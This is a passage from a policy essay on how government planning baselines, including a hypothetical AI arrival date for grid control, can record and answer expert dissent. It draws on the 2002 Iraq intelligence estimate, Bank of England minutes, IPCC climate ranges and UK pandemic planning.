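### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate the wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, an agency that still disagrees can put its own view in the text or a footnote. In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on a war, a senator asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons within three weeks, although estimates normally take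 several months.

The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) forecast that, without nuclear material from abroad, Iraq probably could not make a nuclear weapon until 2007 to 2009. Most agencies thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Much of their case rested on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

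The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. They were poorly suited to centrifuges, and they had the same dimensions and metal as the tubes of a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But other purchases and reports led the department to agree that Iraq had restarted its programme.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and thought they were most likely for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and Iraq's lack of secrecy about buying them. INR also went further than the Energy Department. It saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a coordinated effort to build a bomb, and it declined to "project a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening".

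INR's refusal to estimate a date was reasonable, and an AI forecaster who doubts that a capability will ever arrive could reasonably refuse too. But planners who needed a date didn't get one from the agency that turned out to be closest to the truth. After the invasion, inspectors concluded that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme since 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. Even INR had thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort.

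Readers had to look for the dissent in three places. The Energy Department's view was in a parenthesis inside a bullet point. INR's main statement came at the end of the Key Judgments, though the opening paragraph pointed to it. The claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa were on page 24, but INR's view that they were "highly dubious" was in an annex on page 84.

The phrase "most agencies" also hid a problem with the majority's reasoning. Without the tubes as evidence, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency would not have concluded that Iraq had restarted its programme, but the Energy Department reached that conclusion on other evidence. A reader who believed the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have had no grounds for the conclusion.

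A fairly simple check might have settled the dispute. In early September, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The government's expert committee on nuclear intelligence never met to discuss the tubes in the weeks before the agencies agreed the text, despite several attempts to arrange a meeting.

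### What the public saw

The government published an unclassified version about a week before Congress voted. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two texts and found that the public one left out the dissents of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force, which had disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's drones. Instead, the public version used phrases such as "most analysts assess" and explained only once why some disagreed. A reader would naturally have assumed that the objections came from a few individuals rather than from whole agencies.

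The drafters had also removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five findings, which presented judgements as facts, and had dropped a box showing how confident the agencies were. Some other omissions made the public text less alarming. The two texts differed partly because officials had begun the public paper in May, before anyone had asked for the estimate, and later tried to make them match.

The public learned of the dispute over the tubes partly from an outside research group, the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute (2003) recalled that officials first talked about the tubes in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed, and acknowledged the opposition only after the institute revealed it.

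According to Mother Jones, the dissent reached President George W. Bush in a summary written for him, which said that INR and the Energy Department's intelligence branch thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. Three months later, he told Congress that Iraq was buying them to build a nuclear weapon. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) recounts that some later reports also left out INR's doubts about the uranium. It quotes the acting head of the CIA, John McLaughlin, as saying that anyone who read the whole estimate would find "ample material for serious debate". The full estimate did contain that material, but it was 90 pages long, and the public had only a version that left the debate out.

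The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* now requires estimates to include agencies' alternative views, whereas an older wording left this to the council's judgement. Under the 2015 *Analytic Standards* from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, analysts should tell readers about significant differences between agencies and name indicators that would make an alternative explanation more or less likely. An analyst who thinks a report breaks the standards can complain to an ombudsman.

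These rules would have made the 2002 dissents more visible, and the rule on indicators might have led somebody to look up the Italian rocket. But the rules apply to analysts, not to the politicians who quote them. They also don't require anyone to answer a dissent, and Bush's use of the tubes suggests that showing a dissent to the right person is not always enough.

### Votes and paragraphs at the Bank of England

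The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee vote on interest rates. The Bank publishes each vote by name, so readers know what a dissenter would have done. Dissenters' reasons used to be harder to follow, because the Bank built its communications around a single central forecast for the whole committee.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed how the Bank of England makes forecasts in uncertain times. According to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024), he recommended giving the central forecast less emphasis, adding scenarios, and replacing or overhauling the main model. He also recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which use shading to show the probability of other outcomes. He warned that small quarterly updates might make the Bank slow to recognise bigger changes in the economy.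 The Bank adopted all 12 recommendations, as MNI's *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message* reported, though it has taken years to carry them out.

The most useful change for recording dissent came in November 2025, when the Bank of England began giving each member of its Monetary Policy Committee space in the minutes to explain their own view, a plan Reuters (2025) had reported in October. The minutes of that meeting, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (Bank of England, 2025), record a 5–4 vote and still refer to "some members" who worried about persistent inflation, but readers could now find out who they were. Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, used the new paragraphs to work out that only the governor, Andrew Bailey, had not found the decision clear-cut, which made his the vote to watch.

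Named reasons also let people check a dissenter's record, though the result can be ambiguous. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, opposed a rate cut in August 2024 because changes in how firms set wages and prices might have made inflation more persistent. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* (2025), Pill noted that inflation was heading for 4%, about 1.5 percentage points above the forecast made a year earlier. But in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026), another member, Taylor, attributed the rise mostly to one-off tax and regulated price changes, and recorded that it had since begun to subside. Both explanations fit a temporary rise in headline inflation, so to test them the two would have needed to agree beforehand on a measure for which they expected different results.

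In April 2026, with the Iran war pushing up energy prices, the Bank went further and replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, from mild (A) to severe (C), according to investingLive (2026). Members could then explain their disagreements by referring to the scenarios. Swati Dhingra, for example, thought rates were already high enough for Scenario B.

None of the three scenarios quite suited Megan Greene, so she used her own. *Treasury Committee Re-appointment Questionnaire for Megan Greene* (Greene, 2026) describes this "Scenario M", in which higher energy prices feed into wages and other prices more than in B, but energy is less expensive than in C. Bank staff estimated what would happen if the committee prepared for the wrong scenario and corrected course the next year. If it held rates and Scenario M happened, inflation would peak higher and stay above target for the rest of the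 forecast. If it raised rates unnecessarily, the economy would be only slightly weaker and inflation would return to target by the end of the forecast.

Greene therefore voted for a rise to 4% in June, as did Pill (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England policymakers set out views on rates outlook in minutes*). Her dissent is a very good model for dissent from an AI planning baseline because she gave an alternative forecast, a reason for it, the consequences of being wrong in each direction and an exact action. Someone who doubted Scenario M could still agree that it was worth guarding against.

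The committee raised the rate to 4% in November by eight votes to one. The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023* reports that the dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted 4.25%. The November rise does not show that Greene was right in June, because by November the other members had seen months more of high energy prices.

By July the Bank of England had gone back to a central projection (*Monetary Policy Report*, July 2026). In November it published two scenarios alongside its projection, which it called a reasonable baseline for the economic outlook (*Monetary Policy Report*, November 2026). The February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had described a reasonable baseline for how "the majority" of the committee expected the economy to develop. That wording is better because it shows readers that a minority expected something different.

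Greene also sees a drawback in the new arrangements. Members used to have to argue over a shared forecast, but now each could pick a favourite scenario, vote, write 200 words and stop trying to persuade the others. She would keep a regular meeting at which all members contribute to a joint text. An AI panel should do the same, and its members should write dissents only after they have discussed the joint text.

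### Anonymous dots and minority reports

The Federal Reserve took a different approach in 2012, when it introduced a chart that shows each policymaker's view of the appropriate interest rate at the end of each year as an anonymous dot. Anonymity makes it easier to give an unpopular number, and readers can see at a glance how far opinions differ. But they can't tell who wants a much lower rate or why. They also can't tell what inflation that person expects, because nothing links a dot to the same person's other forecasts. Without this information, nobody can respond to the reasoning behind an outlying view.

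Scientific committees differ in how they report dissent. The UN's AI panel publishes only what the United Nations calls a "broad consensus". The European Medicines Agency's committees must try to reach a consensus, but if they fail, EU law requires their opinion to include the minority positions and the reasons for them. Since the question is usually whether to approve a medicine, a regulator can easily see what the minority would do.

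Some bodies let a member add a personal statement, as the physicist Richard Feynman did in an appendix to the official inquiry's report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle accident. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman sided with the engineers, which meant that anyone planning 100 flights should expect to lose about one shuttle. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

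| Practice | Alternative figure or choice | Reasons | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq estimate, classified | INR gave no date | Yes | Nobody had to reply |
| Iraq estimate, public | None | Once, briefly | Nobody had to reply |
| Bank of England minutes | A preferred interest rate | Yes, by name | The committee votes again at its next meeting |
| Federal Reserve chart | A preferred interest rate | No | Policymakers submit new dots a few months later |
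| European Medicines Agency opinion | Usually approval or refusal | Yes | The European Commission decides on the medicine |

The Bank's dissenters can argue their case again every few weeks because the committee meets regularly to set the rate. An AI baseline could stand for years, so a dissent from it needs a date by which it will be reconsidered.

### Europe's qualified alerts

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets the Act's scientific panel raise concerns between regular reports by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for stricter supervision. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company that provides the model. The Commission can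 then demand documents or test the model, but Article 90 does not oblige it to act and sets no deadline for a reply.

The article gives this power to the panel as a body and does not specify what happens when members disagree. Under the Commission's standard rules, expert groups decide by consensus where possible and otherwise by simple majority, and members who vote against an opinion or abstain can attach their reasons. This is sensible for opinions but works less well for alerts, because the few members who notice a danger first cannot send an alert if it needs a majority.

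Alerts also concern models that already give grounds for suspicion, so they would not help a member who only thought that an official date was four years too late. The best feature of an alert is that a named official receives it, and a dissent record could work the same way.

### A model dissent record

A record for the grid baseline could have five entries:

1. The alternative figure, with a range. A forecaster who thinks the AI may never arrive can give the chance of arrival by certain years instead of a date.
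2. The reasons, including whether the disagreement is about facts, about which model of AI progress to use or about values. Sarma and colleagues consider this distinction more useful to decision-makers than consensus.
3. The evidence that would settle the matter, and how the forecaster would change the figure in response.
4. The decisions that would change if the forecaster were right.
5. The person who must reply, and the date by which they must do so.

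The table shows a completed record for one member of each camp. The dates follow from the two camps' forecasts and the lead times used earlier. The test scores are invented.

| Entry | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative figure | 2029 (80% range 2028 to 2032) | 2041 (80% range 2034 to 2055) |
| Reasons | AI is speeding up its own development, and simulators give it unlimited practice. The dispute is about models of progress. | Passing needs near-perfect reliability, and grid companies hold the necessary data. The dispute is about models of progress and partly about facts. |
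| Evidence | If the best system handles fewer than 200 of the 300 emergencies in December 2028, the forecaster moves to 2033 or later. | If the best system handles more than 270 in December 2028, the forecaster moves to 2033 or earlier. |
| Decisions | Put retired controllers on call in 2027. Start the emergency law and back-up rooms in 2027, not 2030 and 2031. | Start training controllers in 2035, not 2027. Start the law in 2038 and the rooms in 2039. |
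| Reply | Energy minister, by 31 January 2027 | Education minister, by 31 March 2027, before the first course opens |

The early forecaster would still start training in 2027 but would also want a stopgap. On the invented costs used earlier, keeping retired controllers on call until 2033 costs £30 million and would prevent £200 million of blackout damage if the AI arrived in 2029. If the only other possibility is that it arrives in 2033 or later, the stopgap is worth buying for a minister who gives the 2029 date at least a 15% chance.

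The late forecaster's advice is much riskier to follow. Delaying the training by eight years would save £80 million in upkeep if the AI arrived in 2041, but would cost a net £720 million if it arrived in 2033. The delay would be worthwhile only if the education minister thought 2041 at least nine times as likely as 2033. A minister who found both dissents equally plausible could sensibly act on the first but not the second.

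Forecasters who dissent should choose the evidence that would change their minds, because officials can easily pick evidence that would not. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise long-timeline assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That might not persuade this late forecaster, because automating AI research would not supply the grid companies' data.

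The test result will come too late for the first decisions, so the minister must reply before it arrives. The minister can reply that nothing will change, but has to explain why and answer the forecaster's reasons. EU food law has an even stronger rule for disagreements between the European Food Safety Authority and other EU scientific bodies. They must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document setting out what they dispute and where the data are uncertain. The chief scientific adviser could ask the two camps for something similar.

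### An excuse to ignore the baseline?

Officials could use published dissents to justify ignoring the 2033 baseline. A finance ministry that did not want to pay for training could cite the forecaster who expects a later date, and an energy department that wanted new control rooms could cite the one who expects an earlier date.

Keeping the instruction separate from the argument would prevent this. When Mann voted for 4.25%, everyone still knew that the Bank's rate was 4%. In the same way, departments would have to plan for 2033 until the owner of the baseline changed it. A dissent would entitle its author to an answer, but a department that wanted to plan for another date would have to apply for an exception and show how it would cope if the opposite dissent proved right. The finance ministry, for example, would have to explain what the country should do in 2029 if it had no trained controllers.

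That rule would not stop a department from quietly delaying. But it could do that without a dissent record, since anyone can find a well-known expert who expects AI to take decades. Leaving the late forecast out of the official document would only mean that no minister had to answer it. Once the education minister has explained in writing why training will go ahead, officials who cite 2041 have to address that explanation.

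Too many dissents could be a bigger practical problem, because ministers will not write careful replies to 11 forecasters every year. The owner can keep the number down by rejecting any record with an empty entry. A forecaster who expects the AI in 2034 but would not change any of the government's plans does not need a record, because the pooled distribution already includes that forecast.

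## How an agreed figure can silence minority views, and how to tell

The owner of a baseline may invite dissents and receive none because the panel agrees, or because the official date has changed which forecasts experts are willing to give, which questions officials pay them to study, or who stays on the panel. The owner can't tell which from the lack of dissents alone.

### Forty years of the same range

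In 1979, a report from the US National Academy of Sciences put climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, used the same range in its early reports and again in 2013.

| Assessment | Range | What the range meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
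| 1979, National Academy of Sciences | 1.5 to 4.5°C | No stated probability |
| Early 1990s, IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5°C | A summary of results from different models |
| 2007, IPCC | 2 to 4.5°C | "Likely", with a most likely value of about 3°C |
| 2013, IPCC | 1.5 to 4.5°C | At least a two-in-three chance, with no best estimate |
| 2021, IPCC | 2.5 to 4°C | "Likely", with a best estimate of 3°C |

In a 1998 study, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues described the estimated range for climate sensitivity as an anchoring device. Lahn explains their argument in *Boundary Objects*. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. When they had to brief governments, it became shorthand for how much warming to expect, and the IPCC's chair presented the range as a key message at the first UN climate conference in 1995. Scientists and diplomats could both use the range without agreeing on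 exactly what it meant.

This suggests that negotiation helped set the range. A judgement with no stated probability, a summary of model results and an interval with a two-in-three chance of containing the true value would be unlikely to have exactly the same ends by chance.

The other explanation is that the evidence did not support a narrower range. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues point out in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* that none of the evidence is conclusive on its own, and that most scientists fully understand only one or a few kinds of it. Researchers also used different definitions, which made their estimates look more contradictory than they were. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Carbon Brief that it was wrong to think the uncertainty had stayed the same since the 1970s, because there was so much the 1979 group did not know.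 On this view, the original range was too narrow for its time, and later research gradually justified it.

The IPCC was also willing to change its numbers. It gave a most likely value of about 3°C in 2007 but declined to give one in 2013 because different lines of evidence disagreed (Pearce 2013). If the panel had only wanted to look united, it would probably have kept the 3°C.

In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues rebuilt the estimate from three lines of evidence: the processes that amplify or dampen warming, the warming measured so far, and the climates of the distant past. They examined how far these lines shared assumptions and how the result would change if they dropped one entirely. They found a two-in-three chance that the true value lay between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The following year, the IPCC adopted a range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as its old one. In its *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*,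 it credited better knowledge of climate processes and past climates.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The evidence explains why the range stayed wide, and anchoring helps explain why its endpoints stayed the same. The 2021 revision raised the bottom by 1°C but lowered the top by only 0.5°C, so the old range had mainly made mild warming look too likely.

A planning figure of 2033 for the grid control test could remain in use in the same way if the regulator changed the test and nobody recalculated the date. An auditor can ask when somebody last derived the figure from the evidence rather than adjusting the previous figure.

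### Planning for the wrong pandemic

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2019 risk assessment included two reasonable worst cases for new diseases. In one, a flu pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a different infectious disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200.

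By June 2023, Britain had recorded about 226,000 deaths involving Covid-19, roughly a quarter of the planners' figure for flu and more than a thousand times their figure for other diseases. The planners had recognised that a pandemic could kill that many people, but they had assumed that only flu would do so.

Planners expected health workers to stop the small outbreak by tracing each patient's contacts, but they assumed that little would stop the spread of the flu pandemic. As a result, nobody built a system that could trace contacts on a national scale.

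The figure of 200 deaths obscured an expert committee's advice in 2013 that a new infectious disease was likely to appear, but that nobody could yet estimate anything more about its likelihood or impact. The health department based its scenario solely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed 774 people worldwide.

Hallett found that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. Civil Service World notes that some former ministers, including David Cameron, also blamed groupthink, while other senior figures did not. Much of the evidence suggests instead that nobody asked the experts. The chair of the vaccination committee could not recall the health department ever asking the committee to plan for a pandemic other than flu. A virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses said that officials had filled its agendas,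 and that she had assumed other groups were discussing the rest.

A former chair of that committee, Jonathan Van-Tam, thought advisers should keep to the questions they are given. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, proposed that they spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on issues it has not asked about. Hallett agreed with Whitty. Van-Tam's rule makes advisers easier to manage, but it works only if officials already know which questions to ask.

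Some people did object, including Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser. He told the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention. He repeated this to officials twice in 2014 and told the inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record". The problem was that nobody had to act on what he said, even though he had access to the most senior people in government.

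Officials could also answer anyone worried about coronaviruses by pointing to a national contingency plan for SARS, which the risk assessments mentioned repeatedly from 2008 to 2019. Hallett asked for the plan, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Planning for flu was reasonable. It was, and still is, the greatest predictable threat of its kind, and experts across the Western world said so. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, argued that it could not plan for everything and did not have the staff for several pandemic scenarios. That is a fair reason not to write 20 scenarios, but a weaker reason not to write a second large one, especially since British scientists had already identified coronaviruses as a "clear and present danger".

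Hallett recommended a wider range of scenarios, regular use of external "red teams" to attack the government's plans, and an independent statutory body to advise on emergencies. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, all four UK governments had replied by its deadline in January 2025. The UK government had already added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022. Its red-teaming of the latest capabilities assessment and its review of risk methods are also steps towards what Hallett recommended.

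Mengesha and colleagues apply the flu lesson to AI, arguing that preparations for one scenario seldom work well in another. A dissent record would not solve this problem, because nobody dissents from an assumption that everyone shares. The early and late camps disagree about when an AI system will pass the grid control test, but both may assume that the regulator will test the system before anyone uses it. Outsiders are more likely to question that assumption. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians into AI forecasting, partly to challenge shared assumptions.

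### The Pentagon's common starting point

The American defence department adopted a common baseline for much the same reason that the departments in the grid example need one. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) describes how each military service used its own assumptions in the 1990s, and these tended to favour the forces it already preferred. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary from 2001, had no objective way to choose between more ships for the navy and more fighters for the air force, because meetings got stuck on whose assumptions were right.

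In 2002, the department began to produce shared scenarios. Each was meant to include an outline of the threat, a plan of operations and a detailed list of the units needed. The services would all start from these and then explore different ways to meet the threat.

The services mostly did not explore alternatives to the scenarios. Defence officials told GAO that the services had used their role in writing the scenarios to get their favoured forces included. The services then stayed close to the scenarios in their own analysis, which supported the forces already in their budgets. They were reluctant to carry out or share bolder work because they feared losing forces or limiting their options.

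They also rarely tested the main assumptions. All four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more.

The department's guidance encouraged innovative approaches but did not specifically require the services to examine alternatives. A service that volunteered to show how the country could manage with fewer of that service's ships or aircraft would have given its rivals an argument to use against it.

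The baseline was also slow to change. Officials needed one to two years to build and approve a single list of units, partly because they wanted everyone involved to agree. They stopped making the lists in 2012 and writing the operational plans in 2015, and they retired the existing plans in March 2018. The services were still using those out-of-date plans that September, and some had made their own updates, so the shared plans no longer kept their analyses comparable, as they were supposed to.

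A February 2022 memo was meant to fix this. GAO reports that joint analysis must now include at least one case built on the common starting point, and that the department expects other cases that differ from it. Analysts must also offer several options and test how new technology would perform under different conditions. GAO has marked its recommendations as implemented, but a memo is weak evidence that the services are more interested in studying alternatives.

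An AI baseline could use the same rule, with each department costing its plans for 2033 and at least one other date. Keeping the baseline short would also help. If the energy department helped to write a long one, the department could include its back-up control rooms among the assumptions, and every later study would seem to confirm that the country needed them.

### What a panel leaves out

A panel can also reach agreement by omitting whatever its members can't agree on. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme describes a dispute over the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 2007 report. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the projections were much too conservative because the need for consensus had led the IPCC to discount new and uncertain research on how ice sheets move and break up.

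Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued more broadly in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, which then became fixed in policymakers' minds as numbers. In their view, governments now accepted the basic science and needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than further consensus, which may exclude or play down the extreme possibilities.

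In the earlier sea-wall example, this kind of omission matters most to the builder with the most to lose. Suppose the forecast had left out a 10% chance that melting ice would add another 50 cm. Including it would raise the housing estate's allowance (the 75% quantile) from 90 to 96 cm, a difference most builders could ignore, but it would raise the nuclear power station's (the 99% quantile) from 140 to 160 cm.

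An AI panel could leave out views that point to earlier or later arrival. If it can't agree on whether AI will speed up its own development, it might use only the forecasts that assume no speed-up. Or it might leave out the possibility that the capability never arrives, because nobody knows what probability to give it. The table shows both omissions, using the two camps' forecasts with equal weights and an invented 20% chance of "never".

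| What the panel includes | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late camp only | 7.9 years | 15 years | 28.5 years |
| Both camps | 2.0 years | 6.7 years | 22.8 years |
| Both camps and a 20% chance of "never" | 2.1 years | 10.8 years | None |

Leaving out the early camp adds almost six years to the date for the reserve of controllers, which uses the 10% quantile. Leaving out the "never" forecasts barely changes that date, but it makes the median four years earlier. The college that trains everyday controllers planned to end its lease at the 90% quantile. When the "never" forecasts are included, that quantile has no date, so the college should keep renewing the lease.

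A possibility can also disappear between the full report and the summary. *Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) found that IPCC authors reported conflicting views in their chapters, as the rules required, but the summaries for policymakers did not show where scientists disagreed. A minister would have had to read the entire 2007 assessment to find out. IPCC procedures allow formal minority reports on the summaries, though Hulme notes that people rarely use them.

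### Should experts speak with one voice?

People who seek consensus have good reasons. When governments set up the IPCC in 1988, studies of climate change contradicted each other, and negotiators needed some common ground. Its first chairman, Bert Bolin, wanted to bring order to what he saw as chaos in the public's view of the science. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that scientists "speaking with one voice" is central to how science works. If experts disagree about the same evidence, an outsider may reasonably wonder whether they have tried hard enough to resolve their differences, or whether politics has influenced their judgment.

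Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, thinks democracies make better decisions when experts keep several interpretations open. Hulme and the philosopher Miriam Solomon also favour more plural advice. Hulme sets out three arguments for it:

- A group that must agree may do so too early, to protect its authority.
- A published minority view shows readers that the procedure was fair, which can increase their trust in the majority.
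- Courts and parliaments have authority even though their members often vote against each other.

Hulme also cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same data, so disagreement does not show that somebody has been careless.

Relying on unanimity also makes a panel easy to attack. Hulme observes that many of the IPCC's critics share its defenders' belief that proper science ends in agreement. If that were true, a single credible dissenter could discredit the whole report. If a panel had published a vote of nine to two, the two dissenters could do much less to discredit its report.

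The best argument against publishing every dissent is that it could help people who manufacture doubt. Nerlich (2015) describes how, after climate scientists' private emails were released, opponents picked out a few quotations to support an old claim that the science was a hoax. Van der Sluijs and colleagues, who favour more openness, accept that it can draw so much attention to minority views that people forget what most scientists agree on.

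Seeking consensus did not keep politics out of climate science. For about 20 years, Dutch ministers answered questions about scientific uncertainty by pointing to the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that this turned the political dispute into a dispute about the science, because anyone who wanted to change the policy had to attack the reports. In the United States, more consensus reports did not reduce the conflict. It's hard to know how either debate would have gone with more open disagreement, but consensus clearly protected the science from politics less than its supporters had hoped.

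Expert agreement is stronger evidence on some questions than on others. According to the philosopher Boaz Miller, a consensus is a sign of knowledge when the experts share standards of evidence and come from varied backgrounds, and when different kinds of evidence point the same way. Research on whether people are warming the climate comes much closer to meeting these conditions than research on how fast Antarctic ice will melt.

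An AI panel could meet the first condition by adopting a clear definition, such as the grid control test, and the third by recruiting widely. It cannot yet meet the second, because the evidence on AI progress supports very different dates. A minister should therefore be suspicious of unanimous agreement on a single date. Agreement on a pooled distribution, the kind the earthquake committee SSHAC sought, would be worth much more.

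Manufactured doubt is also harder to recognise in AI than in climate policy, where the main commercial interest was in delay. A company that sells AI gains from forecasts of early arrival when it is seeking investors and from forecasts of late arrival when it is resisting regulation. The owner of a baseline therefore has to examine the reasons and evidence behind each forecast, because its direction doesn't show whether it is self-interested.

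### Signs an auditor can check

Nobody needed to forbid dissent in any of these cases, so an auditor who looks only for suppressed memos may find nothing. Examining what happened to the forecasts, the money and the people is more useful. The auditor also needs to be independent of the baseline's owner and have a right to see documents. Hallett could discover that the SARS plan was missing partly because a public inquiry can demand evidence.

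The most obvious warning sign is that forecasts cluster around the official date after its publication. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures, and 2033 is fairly comfortable for everybody because it lets them put off the hardest choices while still justifying a budget. But forecasts can also converge because new evidence has persuaded people, so clustering alone is weak evidence that the official date has silenced minority views.

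An experiment can help separate the two explanations. The auditor finds 40 outside experts who have not seen the official date and gives them the same evidence. The auditor then tells a random half that the government is planning for 2033. Suppose 12 of the 20 who know the date give a forecast within two years of it, compared with four of the 20 who don't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time, and differences in evidence cannot explain the gap because both groups saw the same material.

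Forecasters may also converge because they use the same AI tools. Sarma and colleagues disclose that three language models drafted most of their report, with researchers directing, checking and revising the text. That is a reasonable way to work, but if every member of a panel asked the same model to summarise the evidence, their forecasts would be less independent than they looked.

The auditor can next check whether anyone has funded work on the minority case, by listing every study that departments have commissioned for the baseline and sorting them by the arrival date they assume. If all of them assume 2033, ministers cannot know the consequences of being wrong. A rough benchmark, based on Whitty's rule, is that about a fifth of the panel's time should go to questions the government did not ask.

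Departures from the panel can move the figure even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the panel has 12 members, six who expect the capability early and six who expect it late, and the pooled median is 6.7 years. If four members of the early group leave and nobody replaces them, the median rises to 12.1 years. If four members of the late group leave instead, it falls to 3.7 years. The auditor should compare departures from the two groups, interview the people who left, and recalculate the current figure with their last forecasts included.

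The table applies these signs to both camps and adds two more from the cases above.

| Sign | If early forecasters are losing their voice | If late forecasters are losing their voice | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts cluster | Members who said 2029 now say 2032 | Members who said 2041 now say 2035 | New test results changed their minds |
| Nobody funds the minority case | No department has costed keeping retired controllers on call | No department has costed starting the training later | The answer would not change any decision |
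| Dissenters leave | Most of those who resign expected an early date | Most of those who resign expected a late date | Their terms ended |
| Caveats disappear | Ministers stop mentioning the chance of arrival before 2030 | Ministers stop mentioning the chance that the AI never arrives | A short speech had no room for them |
| Officials cite a plan that nobody can find | "We have a stopgap for an early arrival" | "We can cancel the training if the AI is late" | The plan is classified, and the auditor has not yet asked the right office |

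## When and how to revise the baseline

A planning figure for AI can be sound when ministers adopt it and badly out of date a year later. Its owner therefore has to decide in advance what will trigger a review, who will carry it out and how quickly.

### How fast the evidence ages

The Government Office for Science developed Britain's first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them on 15 June 2026. Departments were still regularly asking for the old set when it was replaced, so a baseline can remain in use after its evidence is out of date. METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The new scenarios cite the 12-hour figure, but the time horizon had more than tripled by September.

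The office's list of critical uncertainties lasted much better than the evidence behind it. The owner of an AI baseline could therefore keep the definitions in one document and the evidence, with its date, in another that is easy to replace.

Hobbs and colleagues published their OECD scenarios in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. A four-month gap is short for an international organisation, but METR later dated the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to that October. In the OECD's slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 can handle well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days. AI had roughly reached that level in software by the autumn of 2026.

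Results from a single test can go out of date even faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A department that cited the March result as evidence that AI could not cope with unfamiliar problems would have had to withdraw the claim within eight months.

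### By calendar or by trigger

The owner can revise the baseline on fixed dates or when a revision trigger occurs. A revision trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that obliges the owner to reopen the baseline. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2026 include examples of both kinds of revision.

In early April, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. The second update came out on 16 August, about six weeks after the quarter ended, because the group had been busy with other publications. It changed the forecast dates only slightly. The third came out on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and changed the dates a lot. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

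The International AI Safety Report follows a more regular schedule. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in autumn 2025. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between annual reviews and less than twofold between quarterly ones.

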